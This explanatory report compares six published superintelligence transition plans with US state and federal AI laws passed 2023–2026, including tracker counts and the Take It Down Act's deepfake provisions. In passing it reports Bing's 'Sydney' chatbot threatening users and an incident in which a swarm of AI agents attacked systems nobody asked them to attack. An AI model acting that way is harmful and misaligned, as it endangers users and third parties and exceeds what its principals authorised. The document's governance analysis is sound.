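# AI laws enacted 2023–2026 that superintelligence transition plans barely mention

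## What are superintelligence transition plans, and do they mention these laws?

A superintelligence transition plan is a published proposal for how governments and companies should move from today's AI to superintelligence without catastrophe, or avoid building it. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Research institutes, a campaign group and the head of an AI company have all written such plans since 2024. Their recommendations mostly concern training very large models, the specialised chips used to train them, and agreements between the United States and China.

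Between 2023 and 2026, legislatures passed laws against sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people, made with AI), laws on chatbots that endanger children, and laws requiring companies to label what their AI systems generate. The plans and these laws cover few of the same subjects, although most of the plans depend on legislatures to carry them out.

### Two kinds of AI law

Present-harm laws address injuries from AI that identifiable people have already suffered. One example is the US federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of someone without their consent, including AI-made images. Other examples are state laws on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user.

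A frontier-risk measure is a legal duty meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable models, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control. One example is a duty to test whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The catastrophe this test guards against has not happened, so its supporters have to argue from experiments, expert opinion and analogy. A few statutes contain both kinds of rule. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, has labeling duties for AI-generated content and separate duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models.

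Those largest models, the most capable of their time, are called frontier models. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators often use a proxy: the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) puts the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same computation every year, so a threshold that marks the frontier when a law passes may be well behind it soon afterwards.

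The plans define superintelligence differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses it to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Aguirre reserves the word for systems that outdo collective human expertise. He calls a system that matches or beats top experts at roughly every intellectual task "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wants to forbid that too, so his limits would apply before AI reached superintelligence.

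In the United States, a bill becomes federal law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass it in identical words and the president signs it. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. After a member introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to a committee, which can hold hearings, rewrite it or leave it alone. Most bills go no further. A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House, but in the Senate 60 of the 100 senators must first agree to end debate on most contested bills. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill introduced in March 2026, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), which would make companies that build the largest models publish certain information about how they train them. States follow much the same process, with a governor instead of a president, and a simple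 majority in each chamber is usually enough. Congress can also displace state law with federal law, which lawyers call preemption.

### Six plans

The six plans in the sample appeared between 2024 and 2026. Each discusses how to reach or avoid superintelligence and recommends government action. They cover the main positions in the debate, from an outright ban to managed competition. All six have American or British authors, so the sample does not represent plans written elsewhere.

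*AI 2027*, perhaps the best-known document in this literature, does not qualify as a plan because it is a forecast. It describes what the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expected to happen, which was far from what the group wanted. The sample includes the group's later scenario because it describes what the group wants to happen.

Three of the plans would stop anyone from building superintelligence for a long time. One of them, *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, has three phases. Phase 0 is a set of national measures that ControlAI expects to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years if carried out correctly. Legislatures would create a licensing regime and a regulator with some independence from politicians. The regulator would limit AI systems that improve themselves, and would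 let companies deploy a system only after they had made a valid safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. Phase 1 adds international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo the national measures, and Phase 2 turns to the science of powerful AI that stays under human control. ControlAI wrote the proposals for policymakers to act on, which makes the plan one of the more directly legislative in the sample.

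Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted the full text of an agreement, which describes how a ban would operate in more detail than the other plans do. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released openly in early 2025, took roughly four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low.

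Member states would verify the agreement mainly by monitoring AI chips. The chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them, so member states could find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and watch how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Because better algorithms could make AI more capable even under a fixed limit on computation, the agreement also restricts some AI research and checks compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Legislatures would have to approve the agreement and turn its prohibitions into domestic law. If the United States joined by treaty, two thirds of the senators present would have to consent, a larger share than an ordinary bill needs.

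Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would draw the line by type of system. He regards the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence as the dangerous one, and would have developers build "Tool AI", which may be very capable but lacks the full combination and stays under human control. His four measures are legislative or can begin that way:

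- standard accounting for the computation that companies use to train and run AI;
- hard caps on that computation, in law and in the chips themselves;
- strict liability for systems that combine the three properties, meaning that the developer pays for harm whether or not anyone proves negligence, with safe harbors for more limited systems;
- tiers of regulation, under which the most capable systems would need guarantees of safety and controllability before development as well as before release.

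Two plans aim to slow development without ending it. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote it as a story in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the plan as a recommendation, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. The Planned Obsolescence post *Total research transparency would be nice* summarizes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier development jointly, so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners. In their summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe the result as about a decade of slower and more transparent development, which would leave time to solve the technical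 safety problem and keep power from concentrating in a few hands. The plan's legislative part is the domestic law that such a deal would need.

The other plan for a slowdown comes from the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI persuaded him, as did an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to do this, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the company's competitors. Second, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, though some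 of this is legally difficult without government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing their own successors without humans able to slow or stop the process), and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole.

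*Superintelligence Strategy* differs from the other five plans because its central mechanism needs no statute. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state racing for sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through espionage and covert interference and, as a last resort, by attacking data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

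Later in their plan, Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures that a legislature could vote on. They want sellers of high-end chips to hold licenses that record each chip's recipient, and they want governments to test whether a model's safeguards would stop someone from getting help with a weapon of mass destruction. They also want developers to be presumed partly responsible when someone misuses their models to cause significant harm. They advise against licensing AI developers because best practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to follow it. Their remaining legislative proposals are subsidies for domestic chip factories and easier immigration for AI scientists.

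The plans disagree about whether to halt AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want exactly the capabilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Scher and colleagues propose verifying compliance by monitoring chips, and consider a halt the only acceptable course while nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The main question is whether rival states can verify each other's restraint. Deepfake laws have no bearing on it, so authors focused on that question have little reason to mention them.

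### Deepfakes, children and labels in the plans

*Superintelligence Strategy* covers topics as varied as drone supply chains and taxes on AI services, but it does not mention deepfakes, intimate imagery, child safety, companion chatbots or watermarks. In a section on false information, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that misleading content distorts public perception and that AI can produce a great deal of it. They recommend no law to address this. They would instead train AI systems to forecast events accurately and give the forecasts to decision-makers, and they hope that agreement among independently built forecasters would restore some common ground about facts. The closest they come to discussing a troubled relationship between a chatbot and its user is the story of "Sydney", Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 declared its love for one user and threatened others. They use the story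 to show that developers cannot predict how their systems will fail, and do not discuss how such conversations may affect users.

Their chapter on legal frameworks is a partial exception. It proposes three duties for AI agents: to take reasonable care toward the public, to be loyal to the person they serve, and not to lie, even in casual settings. A companion chatbot that told a lonely fourteen-year-old it was human would break the third duty and quite possibly the second. Hendrycks and colleagues also want every AI agent to carry an identifier that ties it to a legally responsible person or company. This resembles the labeling rules that legislatures have passed, except that those apply to pictures, recordings and conversations rather than to agents acting online. The plan would therefore regulate some of the same conduct as the present-harm laws, but it bases its rules on general principles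 and does not mention the injuries that led legislators to act.

Aguirre more directly describes the harm that labeling laws address. In a catalog of the ways AGI would damage society, he lists a flood of realistic but false media that would leave people unable to tell what is real or whether a human made it. He adds that many of the risks in the catalog are already coming true with existing systems, and that companies have no market incentive to prevent this "truth decay." Yet none of the four measures in his summary is a labeling rule. He treats the flood as a consequence of building AGI and proposes to prevent it by not building AGI.

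Scher and colleagues mention propaganda, alongside mass surveillance and police-state oppression, as a route to extreme concentrations of power. They think humanity could probably survive these risks, and cite them mainly as further reasons for someone unworried about runaway AI to support a halt. The agreement's main components are a governing council, chip controls, research restrictions, and enforcement against states that don't join. Amodei opens with loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He does build on enacted law about frontier risks, linking to SB 53, a California statute on frontier models, when he discusses risk assessment in the sequel.

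Plan A centers on a deal with China. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* describes it as an argument for an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. When the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, it credited the delay to decisive action by the American and Chinese governments and did not mention deepfakes, children or labels.

| Plan | Central measures | Closest approach to the present-harm laws | Law or mention? |
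|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Licensing, safety cases, international oversight | None among the stated aims of its three phases | Neither, among those aims |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | Deterrence by sabotage, chip tracking, safeguard tests, liability | Misinformation; duties of honesty and loyalty for AI agents | Misinformation mentioned, with AI forecasting as the remedy; general legal duties proposed for agents |
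| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | Caps on computation, strict liability, tiered regulation | Floods of realistic false media | Harm mentioned; no labeling rule among the four main measures |
| MIRI researchers' agreement (2025) | Training limits, chip monitoring, research restrictions | Propaganda as a form of misuse | Harm mentioned; no rule on it among the main components |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) | US–China deal to slow frontier development | None in the group's announcement of the plan | Neither, in that announcement |
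| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026, two parts) | Embedded evaluators, audits, speed limits | None among the risks it opens with or its five legislative principles | Neither, among those principles |

The premise that transition plans barely mention these laws therefore needs some qualification. None of the six plans includes a ban on sexual deepfakes, a rule for companion chatbots or a watermarking duty among its main measures. The premise is less certain for passing remarks, since Plan A runs to 90 pages and the MIRI agreement has four appendices, and either could mention deepfakes somewhere. It is wrong for deceptive content more broadly, which Aguirre discusses as a serious harm, as do Hendrycks and colleagues.

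### The case for leaving these laws out

The simplest defense of the omission is that laws against present harms do not help prevent catastrophe. A duty to take down an intimate image binds the platform hosting it, after someone has posted it, and leaves the developer free to keep training larger models. A watermark helps a viewer identify where a picture came from but does not stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen. If superintelligence on the present course would probably mean extinction, as Scher and colleagues believe, there is no reason to spend pages on rules that would not change that course.

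Aguirre applies this test to the EU's AI Act. He calls the Act significant but notes that it would not directly prevent anyone from developing, deploying or even openly releasing a dangerous system, especially in the United States. By that standard, the Act's labeling duties hardly need discussion. Hendrycks and colleagues make the point more generally, calling AI's challenges "far too broad, and far too serious, for piecemeal measures". Most present-harm laws are piecemeal by design, each providing one remedy for one injury.

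Timing is another reason the plans barely mention these laws. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement cannot pass today, but they want a worked-out text ready for when world leaders decide to act. On that view, how legislatures behave now matters little, because political conditions will be different by then. Aguirre also expects the politics to change. He calls political and social will the key missing ingredient, and thinks it will emerge as people come to see what AI companies are doing.

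### The case for studying them

The same concessions support the opposite conclusion. If the plans lack political will, then the AI laws that did pass are the best available evidence of where it has existed and what legislators asked for when it did. They show which duties lawmakers accepted, how they defined an AI system for legal purposes, and what companies fought or let through. These laws are especially relevant to a plan that relies on events to change minds, because they are cases where events already did. Drafting a treaty in advance also doesn't remove the need for votes before the crisis. Scher and colleagues propose a staged version that builds gradually from current conditions, and its first stages would have to pass legislatures much like the present ones.

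Readers of Plan A quickly noticed the gap. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a supporter asked whether anyone had proposed a bill that supporters could ask their local representatives to back. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, another reader praised the scenario's detail but objected to its politics. This reader wrote that the scenario seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's picture of a race to superintelligence, in which every decision about AI is also a decision about China. Most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects. The reader asked the group to at least list the plan's political assumptions.

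Some of the legal instruments also overlap, even though their subjects differ. Aguirre's strict liability and the presumption of responsibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* both require courts to decide when a developer is responsible for what its model did. A parent who sues a chatbot company over an injured child already raises that question, on facts a jury can understand. Drafters face related problems too. They have to distinguish products that simulate a friend from those that book flights when writing a companion-chatbot law, and dangerous models from merely large ones when writing a frontier law.

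Evidence from one kind of law may carry over badly to the other. Votes for a ban on sexual deepfakes, for example, might predict almost nothing about support for a cap on training computation. The ban costs a frontier developer little, since no serious company depends on sexual deepfakes for revenue, but a cap would restrict the developer's core business and could draw far more determined opposition. Planners would have to consult the legislative record to find out how much the evidence carries over.

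The plans may still run into these laws, because Congress is considering child-safety and frontier-AI rules in the same negotiation. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on AI in 2026. Its first heading, in the copy StratML publishes, is the protection of children, and it asks Congress to build on the Take It Down Act. According to Bloomberg Government, the framework would also override state AI laws, and AI companies have asked for a single federal transparency rule to replace separate ones in California, New York and Colorado. A frontier-risk measure may therefore end up in the same bill as child-safety provisions and a clause overriding state laws. ControlAI has some experience with both issues. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*, submitted to the White House, lists the group's membership of the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes right after *A Narrow Path*.

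## How many AI laws were passed, and on what subjects?

State legislatures in the United States enacted between 100 and 160 AI laws in 2025, depending on who counted. Universities, think tanks, law firms and commercial bill-tracking services all publish totals, and each defines an AI law differently. Deepfake laws make up almost half of the 2025 total under one widely used definition but very little of it under another.

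### State totals since 2023

MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, an overview by a company that tracks state bills for clients, reports that fewer than 200 AI bills were introduced in 2023 but does not say how many passed. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 bills and 99 laws for 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025. These figures use a broad definition of "AI-related" that, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), includes bills that set up study committees, fund AI education, or deal with facial recognition or self-driving cars.

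The highest count for 2025 is 159 AI laws, out of 345 state laws on technology, in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, count roughly 100 laws in 38 states for the same year. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data policy, has a far smaller count because it includes only laws that affect companies developing or deploying AI. Its report *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists a total of 27 such laws in 14 states from 2023 to 2025, plus one federal law, the Take It Down Act.

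| Counter | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything AI-related, including study committees and self-driving cars | 99 laws in 2024; 144 in 2025 |
| NYU's Center on Technology Policy | AI laws, with data center laws counted separately | 159 in 2025; 109 by July 1, 2026 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | AI-related laws | Roughly 100 in 2025 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Laws with implications for private developers and deployers | 27 state laws in 2023–2025 |

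NYU's count for 2026 covers only the first half of the year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) found 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. By the end of 2025, the number of states had reached 46. Brennen suspects that federal pressure kept some states from acting. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws and asked the Commerce Department to look into withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The states that held back do not follow a simple partisan pattern, though. By July, about 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, as had 69% of those under full Democratic control.

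The July figure includes nothing from California, whose session was still open. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed that month: two on AI evaluators and auditors, 13 on children's safety online, seven on data centers, and 13 more AI bills on September 30. Adding the two evaluator and auditor bills, the 13 AI bills from September 30, and the one child-safety bill known to cover companion chatbots would bring NYU's total to 125. A frontier law that Illinois enacted after July 1 would make it 126. This is a rough minimum, since it assumes that NYU would count each of these as an AI law and leaves out whatever other states did in the second half of the year. Even with all 13 child-safety laws included, some of which concern social media feeds rather than AI, 2026 would be about 20 laws short of 2025.

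### Deepfakes in the totals

MultiState sorts the 144 AI laws it counts for 2025 by the kind of duty they create. Deepfakes are the largest subject, with 67 laws (46%). Another 28 laws put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI, 27 contain no mandate, and 22 bind only public bodies. One of those 22, a California law, requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report.

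The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) lists few of the deepfake laws. Its *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026) has only one law under synthetic content, the federal Take It Down Act. FPF's annual survey, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), explains that it leaves out changes to criminal statutes because they seldom create compliance work for AI companies. But many states have dealt with sexual deepfakes through criminal law, usually by extending an existing offense to cover AI-made images. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) reports that 20 states had by then specifically criminalized publishing AI-generated intimate images without consent, and that the other 30 had related laws or active proposals.

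Both rules are reasonable. A compliance lawyer has little use for a list of 67 deepfake laws that mostly bind individuals, but someone who wants to know what legislators were willing to vote for needs it.

By any count, few laws on labeling AI content were passed. FPF lists five entries under "generative AI transparency" for 2024 and 2025, and not all of them are about labeling. One is an Arkansas law about who owns the output of an AI tool. Labeling laws are still important despite their small number, because a single statute in a large state can reach most of the companies that make image generators.

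### Chatbot laws and frontier laws compared

Brennen counts 14 laws (13%) on companion chatbots or similar systems among the 109 enacted by July 1, 2026. The only frontier provision was a narrow one in Connecticut that protects whistleblowers who work for frontier developers. The frontier share is therefore 1 in 109 (0.9%) if that provision counts, or zero if a frontier law has to require risk assessments, incident reports or audits.

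Three months later, adding Illinois and the California signings brought the total to 126 and the number of frontier laws to between one and four. The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois beside California and New York as states with frontier laws. The higher figure also includes Connecticut's provision and the two California laws on evaluators and auditors. These two laws help build a profession of outside checkers but are not themselves a safety regime. Amendments also complicate the count, because Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), a law firm's tracker of more than 200 state AI laws, lists new and substantially updated laws together. A state that revises its frontier statute can therefore appear there a second time.

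The choice of total matters even more. For 2025, FPF lists five chatbot laws and two frontier laws. The two frontier laws are 1.4% of all the 2025 laws MultiState counted, but 7% of those that put specific duties on private companies.

| Laws counted | Chatbot laws | Frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| NYU, 109 laws to July 1, 2026 | 14 (13%) | 0 or 1 (under 1%) |
| The same with Illinois and California's September signings, about 126 laws | At least 15 (12%) | 1 to 4 (1–3%) |
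| MultiState, all 144 laws of 2025 | 5 (3%) | 2 (1%) |
| MultiState, the 28 laws of 2025 with private-sector duties | 5 (18%) | 2 (7%) |
| FPF, 27 state laws of 2023–2025 | 5 (19%) | 2 (7%) |

Chatbot laws outnumber frontier laws in every row. The ratio ranges from 14 to 1 (or 14 to none) to 5 to 2, so it could be true or badly wrong to say that states pass "ten times as many" chatbot laws as frontier laws, depending on the year and the definition.

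Even counts of chatbot laws differ. For 2025, Brennen counts two companion-chatbot laws, from California and New York, while FPF counts five chatbot laws, adding those from Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Maine's law covers any commercial chatbot that might pass for a human, New Hampshire's punishes operators whose chatbots steer children toward sex, drugs or self-harm, and Utah's covers mental health chatbots. None of these three is limited to companion chatbots, so whether to include them depends on whether the count is of companion-chatbot laws or all chatbot laws.

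The 2026 laws raise the same problem. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes one of them, the Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act, which only commissions a study of chatbot regulation. Missouri's legislature passed a bill that includes a ban on AI therapy chatbots, which one tracker might file under chatbots and another under health care. Trackers may also differ on whether to count a bill that is awaiting the governor's decision. Because of a few borderline cases like these, trackers can report 14, 12 or 11 chatbot laws without miscounting.

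Trackers also contain timing errors. Gluck and colleagues finished their survey in October 2025, when nine of the twenty bills they treat as enacted were still awaiting a governor's decision. They marked California's AB 1064, on children and chatbots, as enacted, but the governor vetoed it, as Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) records.

### Bills introduced and laws enacted

Based on MultiState's figures, 12% of AI bills became law in 2025. The company notes that, on average, fewer than 15% of state bills across all subjects become law. Gluck and colleagues followed 210 bills that could affect private companies in 42 states, and about 9% passed.

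The subjects that legislators proposed most often were not the ones on which they passed most. Within FPF's sample, the largest categories of bills were:

- government use of AI (14.6%);
- automated decisions in high-risk areas such as hiring, lending and housing (11.7%);
- generative AI, which mostly meant labeling (10.9%);
- employment (9.6%);
- health (8.8%).

Chatbots made up only 3.8% and frontier or foundation models 2.9%. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, which uses a wider sample, also lists public-sector governance as the most common theme, with 223 bills.

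States enacted no new standalone law on high-risk automated decisions in 2025, despite many bills, 19 of which never got past introduction. By contrast, seven chatbot bills passed at least one chamber and five of them became law, after no state had enacted a chatbot law the year before. Gluck and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two subjects to a general shift from broad frameworks, which industry and free-market groups had opposed, to narrow rules based on disclosure.

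Among bills with duties for industry, the reported success rates for broader groups were 15% for bills aimed at a particular use of AI, 24% for those aimed at a particular technology, and 26% for those about liability. These rates imply more new laws than is consistent with the overall 9% success rate, so they are more reliable for ranking the groups than for estimating a bill's chance of passing.

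Similar frontier bills were proposed in five states in 2025 (California, New York, Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois), and two of the five enacted theirs that year. The large gap between the number of chatbot laws and frontier laws opened in 2026, mainly because legislators introduced many more chatbot bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 of them in 37 states. Brennen counts 14 enacted by July, about 11% of that total. Brennen found only a handful of states with frontier bills modeled on those of California and New York, and one of these, Illinois, passed its bill. These numbers are too small to show which kind of bill is more likely to pass, but they give no evidence that a frontier bill, once introduced, is more likely to fail.

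Democrats introduced more than 75% of the AI bills in FPF's sample, but Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those that governors signed. The Republican share of enacted bills had been closer to 75% before California's large batch at the end of the session, which again shows how much a national count depends on whether it includes California.

### Insurance, pricing, data centers and the rest

State AI law covers much more than deepfakes, chatbots and labeling, the three groups of present-harm laws least related to the transition plans. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) sorts most AI regulation into six areas: deepfakes, companion chatbots, frontier models, automated decision-making, "surveillance pricing" (prices set from what a seller knows about the individual buyer) and the use of AI in licensed professions such as therapy. Labeling is not one of the six.

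Health insurance is one of the more active fields. In 2026, states had enacted at least six laws by July restricting how health insurers use AI, in Republican Iowa as well as Democratic Washington. Judging by Nebraska's and Maryland's 2025 laws, legislators typically worry that an algorithm will refuse treatment without a clinician's judgment. Connecticut and Nebraska both regulated AI-enabled dynamic pricing. California's No Robo Bosses Act forbids employers to rely on AI alone to discipline or fire workers.

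In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, the country's first broad law against algorithmic discrimination, with narrower rules. Brennen describes the year as a near-total collapse for that kind of protection.

NYU counts data center laws separately from its AI total. States enacted 37 of them in 2025 and 28 in the first half of 2026, or 35 with California's seven. For fifteen years such laws had mostly granted tax breaks. Many of the new ones protect households from higher electricity bills, require disclosure of energy and water use, or withdraw the tax breaks. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on building data centers, but the governor vetoed it. Of all the laws in this section, data center laws have the closest physical connection to frontier development, because they govern the buildings where companies train large models. But their stated purposes are electricity prices,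 water and local control, not the kind of training limit Scher and colleagues want.

### A map of 1,000 governance documents

A different method gives a very different ranking. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a language model to identify which risks are covered in AGORA, a CSET collection of about 1,000 AI laws, bills and policies.

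According to CSET, the researchers gave six documents to five language models and six human reviewers, compared the results, and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then rated how well each of more than 950 documents covered every risk in a list drawn up at MIT.

The risks that the most documents covered were system security, "governance failure" (rules and oversight that do not keep up with the technology), weak or unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The fewest documents covered the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from many AI agents interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, the centralization of power, and environmental harm. Two of these neglected risks matter a good deal to the transition plans: concentrated power to Plan A, and swarms of agents to Amodei.

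Security ranks high here and deepfakes dominate MultiState's list, but the findings are compatible because the two sources cover different documents and classify them differently. The MIT team warns that its documents are mostly American, mostly federal and mostly proposals, whereas the state counts contain only enacted state laws. MultiState classifies laws by subject, so it counts a deepfake statute under deepfakes. The language model scored documents by the risks they cover, so a long federal bill on government purchasing could score for security, privacy, reliability and oversight at once. The sectors with the most coverage (public administration, scientific research and national security) are consistent with a mostly federal collection.

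The model's ratings also deserve some caution because it was tested on only six documents before it classified 950. The MIT team found that it tended to overstate the coverage of documents that contained governance-related language. Nearly every document in such a collection discusses governance, so this bias would inflate the ratings for governance failure most and may partly explain that category's high rank.

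### Outside the United States

Other countries have legislated less on general-purpose AI than the number of their policy documents suggests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, with data up to July 30, 2026. It excludes the United States and China. Because it counts individual provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, its figures cannot be compared with the American totals.

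Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies and other unenforceable texts. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Legal duties usually fell on the businesses and platforms that use AI, under regulators whose mandates were older than general-purpose AI. Prohibitions applied to uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as to the systems' capabilities, so enforcement normally has to wait until someone has misused a system.

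## What do the laws on sexual deepfakes require?

Some laws on sexual deepfakes punish whoever publishes the image, others require the platform hosting it to take it down, and a newer group bans the software that produces it. Many of these laws also cover real photographs and videos, since the harm to the victim is much the same. Sexual images of a person, real or AI-generated, that someone publishes without that person's consent are usually called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

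The main American law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not ban making such images or selling software that makes them.

### The crime of publishing an intimate image

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online. A face makes someone identifiable, and a birthmark can too. A synthetic image counts as a "digital forgery", however it was made, if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image of the victim. The definition covers AI-generated pictures and photographs altered by hand, but not obvious cartoons.

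When the victim of a forgery is an adult, prosecutors have to prove that:

- the victim did not consent to the publication;
- the victim had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

For a real image of an adult, the first element is instead that the publisher knew or should have known that the victim could reasonably expect privacy when someone took or obtained the image. Agreeing to pose for a photograph or sending it to a partner does not count as agreeing to its publication.

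When the victim is under 18, prosecutors do not have to prove harm, but they must show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Images that count as child sexual abuse material remain covered by older, harsher laws.

The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it depicts a minor. A court must also order the offender to compensate the victim and to forfeit any proceeds and the equipment used in the crime. The Act exempts people who disclose an image to police, courts or doctors, or who pass it on to get help.

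### One request, from victim to removal

Suppose a college student learns on a Monday morning that someone has posted a forged nude image of her on a social media site. The site must already have a process for removal requests and a conspicuous, plainly worded notice explaining it. Her request has to be in writing and contain:

- her signature, on paper or electronic, or that of someone she has authorized to act for her;
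- enough information for the site to find the image;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the site confirm this;
- a way to contact her.

The Act does not require her to provide a police report or a court order. If the site receives her request at 9 a.m. on Monday, it must remove the image as soon as possible, and by 9 a.m. on Wednesday at the latest. By the same deadline, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. A cropped or recolored version is not identical, so she may have to report it separately. She also has to send a new request to every other site that hosts the picture, because each platform is responsible only for its own copies.

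The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, including messages, videos, images, games and audio. It also applies to any public site that makes NCII available in the regular course of its business. Internet access providers and email are exempt, as are sites whose operators choose most of the content and where user comments are incidental, such as a typical news site.

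If the image is still up after Wednesday, the student can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs victims to a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov. The agency can then investigate the platform and take it to court. The Act treats a failure to "reasonably comply" as a breach of an FTC trade rule, which allows civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It also covers non-profit organizations, which are normally outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

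The penalty money would go to the government. The removal section contains no private right of action, so the student cannot sue the platform under it if the FTC does nothing.

### From a school incident to a signature in nineteen months

The push for a federal law grew largely out of incidents at schools. In October 2023, classmates of two high school girls used "nudify" tools to digitally undress them in pictures from their social media profiles. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, recounts how the outrage led to a June 2024 hearing where the girls' families called for federal action. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act, and other members of both parties soon signed on. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it in 2025.

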